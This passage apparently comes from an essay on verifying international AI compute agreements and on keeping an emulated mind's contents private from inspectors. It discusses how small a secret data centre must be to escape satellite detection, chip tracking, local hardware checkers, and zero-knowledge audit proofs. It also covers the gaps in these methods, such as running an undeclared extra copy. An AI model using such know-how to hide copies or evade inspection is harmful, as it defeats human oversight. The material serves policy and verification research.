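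The inspector has to find unknown machines by other means. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, examine how small a secret data centre must be to escape detection. One with the computing power of 10,000 NVIDIA H100 chips draws about 10 megawatts and needs unusually large cooling equipment, so satellites can usually find it if it isn't camouflaged. At 1,000 chips, the cooling equipment resembles that of a hospital or hotel. At 100, everything fits in a 12-metre container with nothing distinctive on the outside.

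Koopmanschap and Barten's paper is about agreements to limit the most powerful AI systems, which usually need far more hardware than a single mind might. If a copy needs eight chips, that container could hold 12 copies. They also estimate that investigators may be unable to trace the owners of around a million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips.

Tracking chips from the factory may work better than searching for buildings. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) favours tracking because only a few companies make the chips. For declared sites, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests checking that a data centre's design contains no hidden rooms. Together with whistleblowers, these methods could make it risky for the host to run a secret fourth copy, but they wouldn't let the host prove that there isn't one.

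### Keeping the mind's contents private

The evidence that would reveal the most about the engine to the inspector could also expose the most about the mind. If an emulator runs a piece of code whenever a particular neuron fires, a branch trace like *OAT*'s could show which neurons fired and when. Logs of the mind's state would contain its memories. The leased engine exposes much less, because the server receives only hashes, instance numbers and when each copy ran.

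An inspector who still wanted runtime checks could have a program on the machine do them and report only a verdict. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes a processor beside the AI chip that checks the chip's activity locally, so sensitive data need not leave the device. Petrie and colleagues give the example of a report certifying only that certain devices have followed certain rules up to a certain time.

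Bing, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *INTCC*, add a mathematical proof to this kind of check. Their system is for analysts who work on someone else's private data and don't want an auditor to learn their methods. Trusted software in a confidential virtual machine records what the analyst does and *commits* to the record, which fixes its contents without disclosing them. A *zero-knowledge proof* then shows that the recorded actions comply with an agreed policy while keeping the rest secret. The system slowed the fine-tuning of language models by less than 5% and data analysis by less than 17%. The auditor still has to trust the attested software to keep an accurate record, because a proof about a false record would also pass.

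With a local checker, both the inspector and the mind must trust the hardware's manufacturer and the people who wrote and reviewed the checker. Petrie and colleagues want the whole design to be open source so that rival parties can examine it. The mind must also trust whoever can update the checker, because a checker that now reports only a verdict could report much more after an update. Petrie and colleagues doubt that early versions could restrict what later updates do.

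Verdicts can also leak information. If the inspector could choose a new yes-or-no question each time, 20 answers could pick out one possibility from more than a million, and the questions might be about the mind's beliefs. The rules would therefore have to be public, fixed in advance and limited to matters such as which file is running and how many copies there are.
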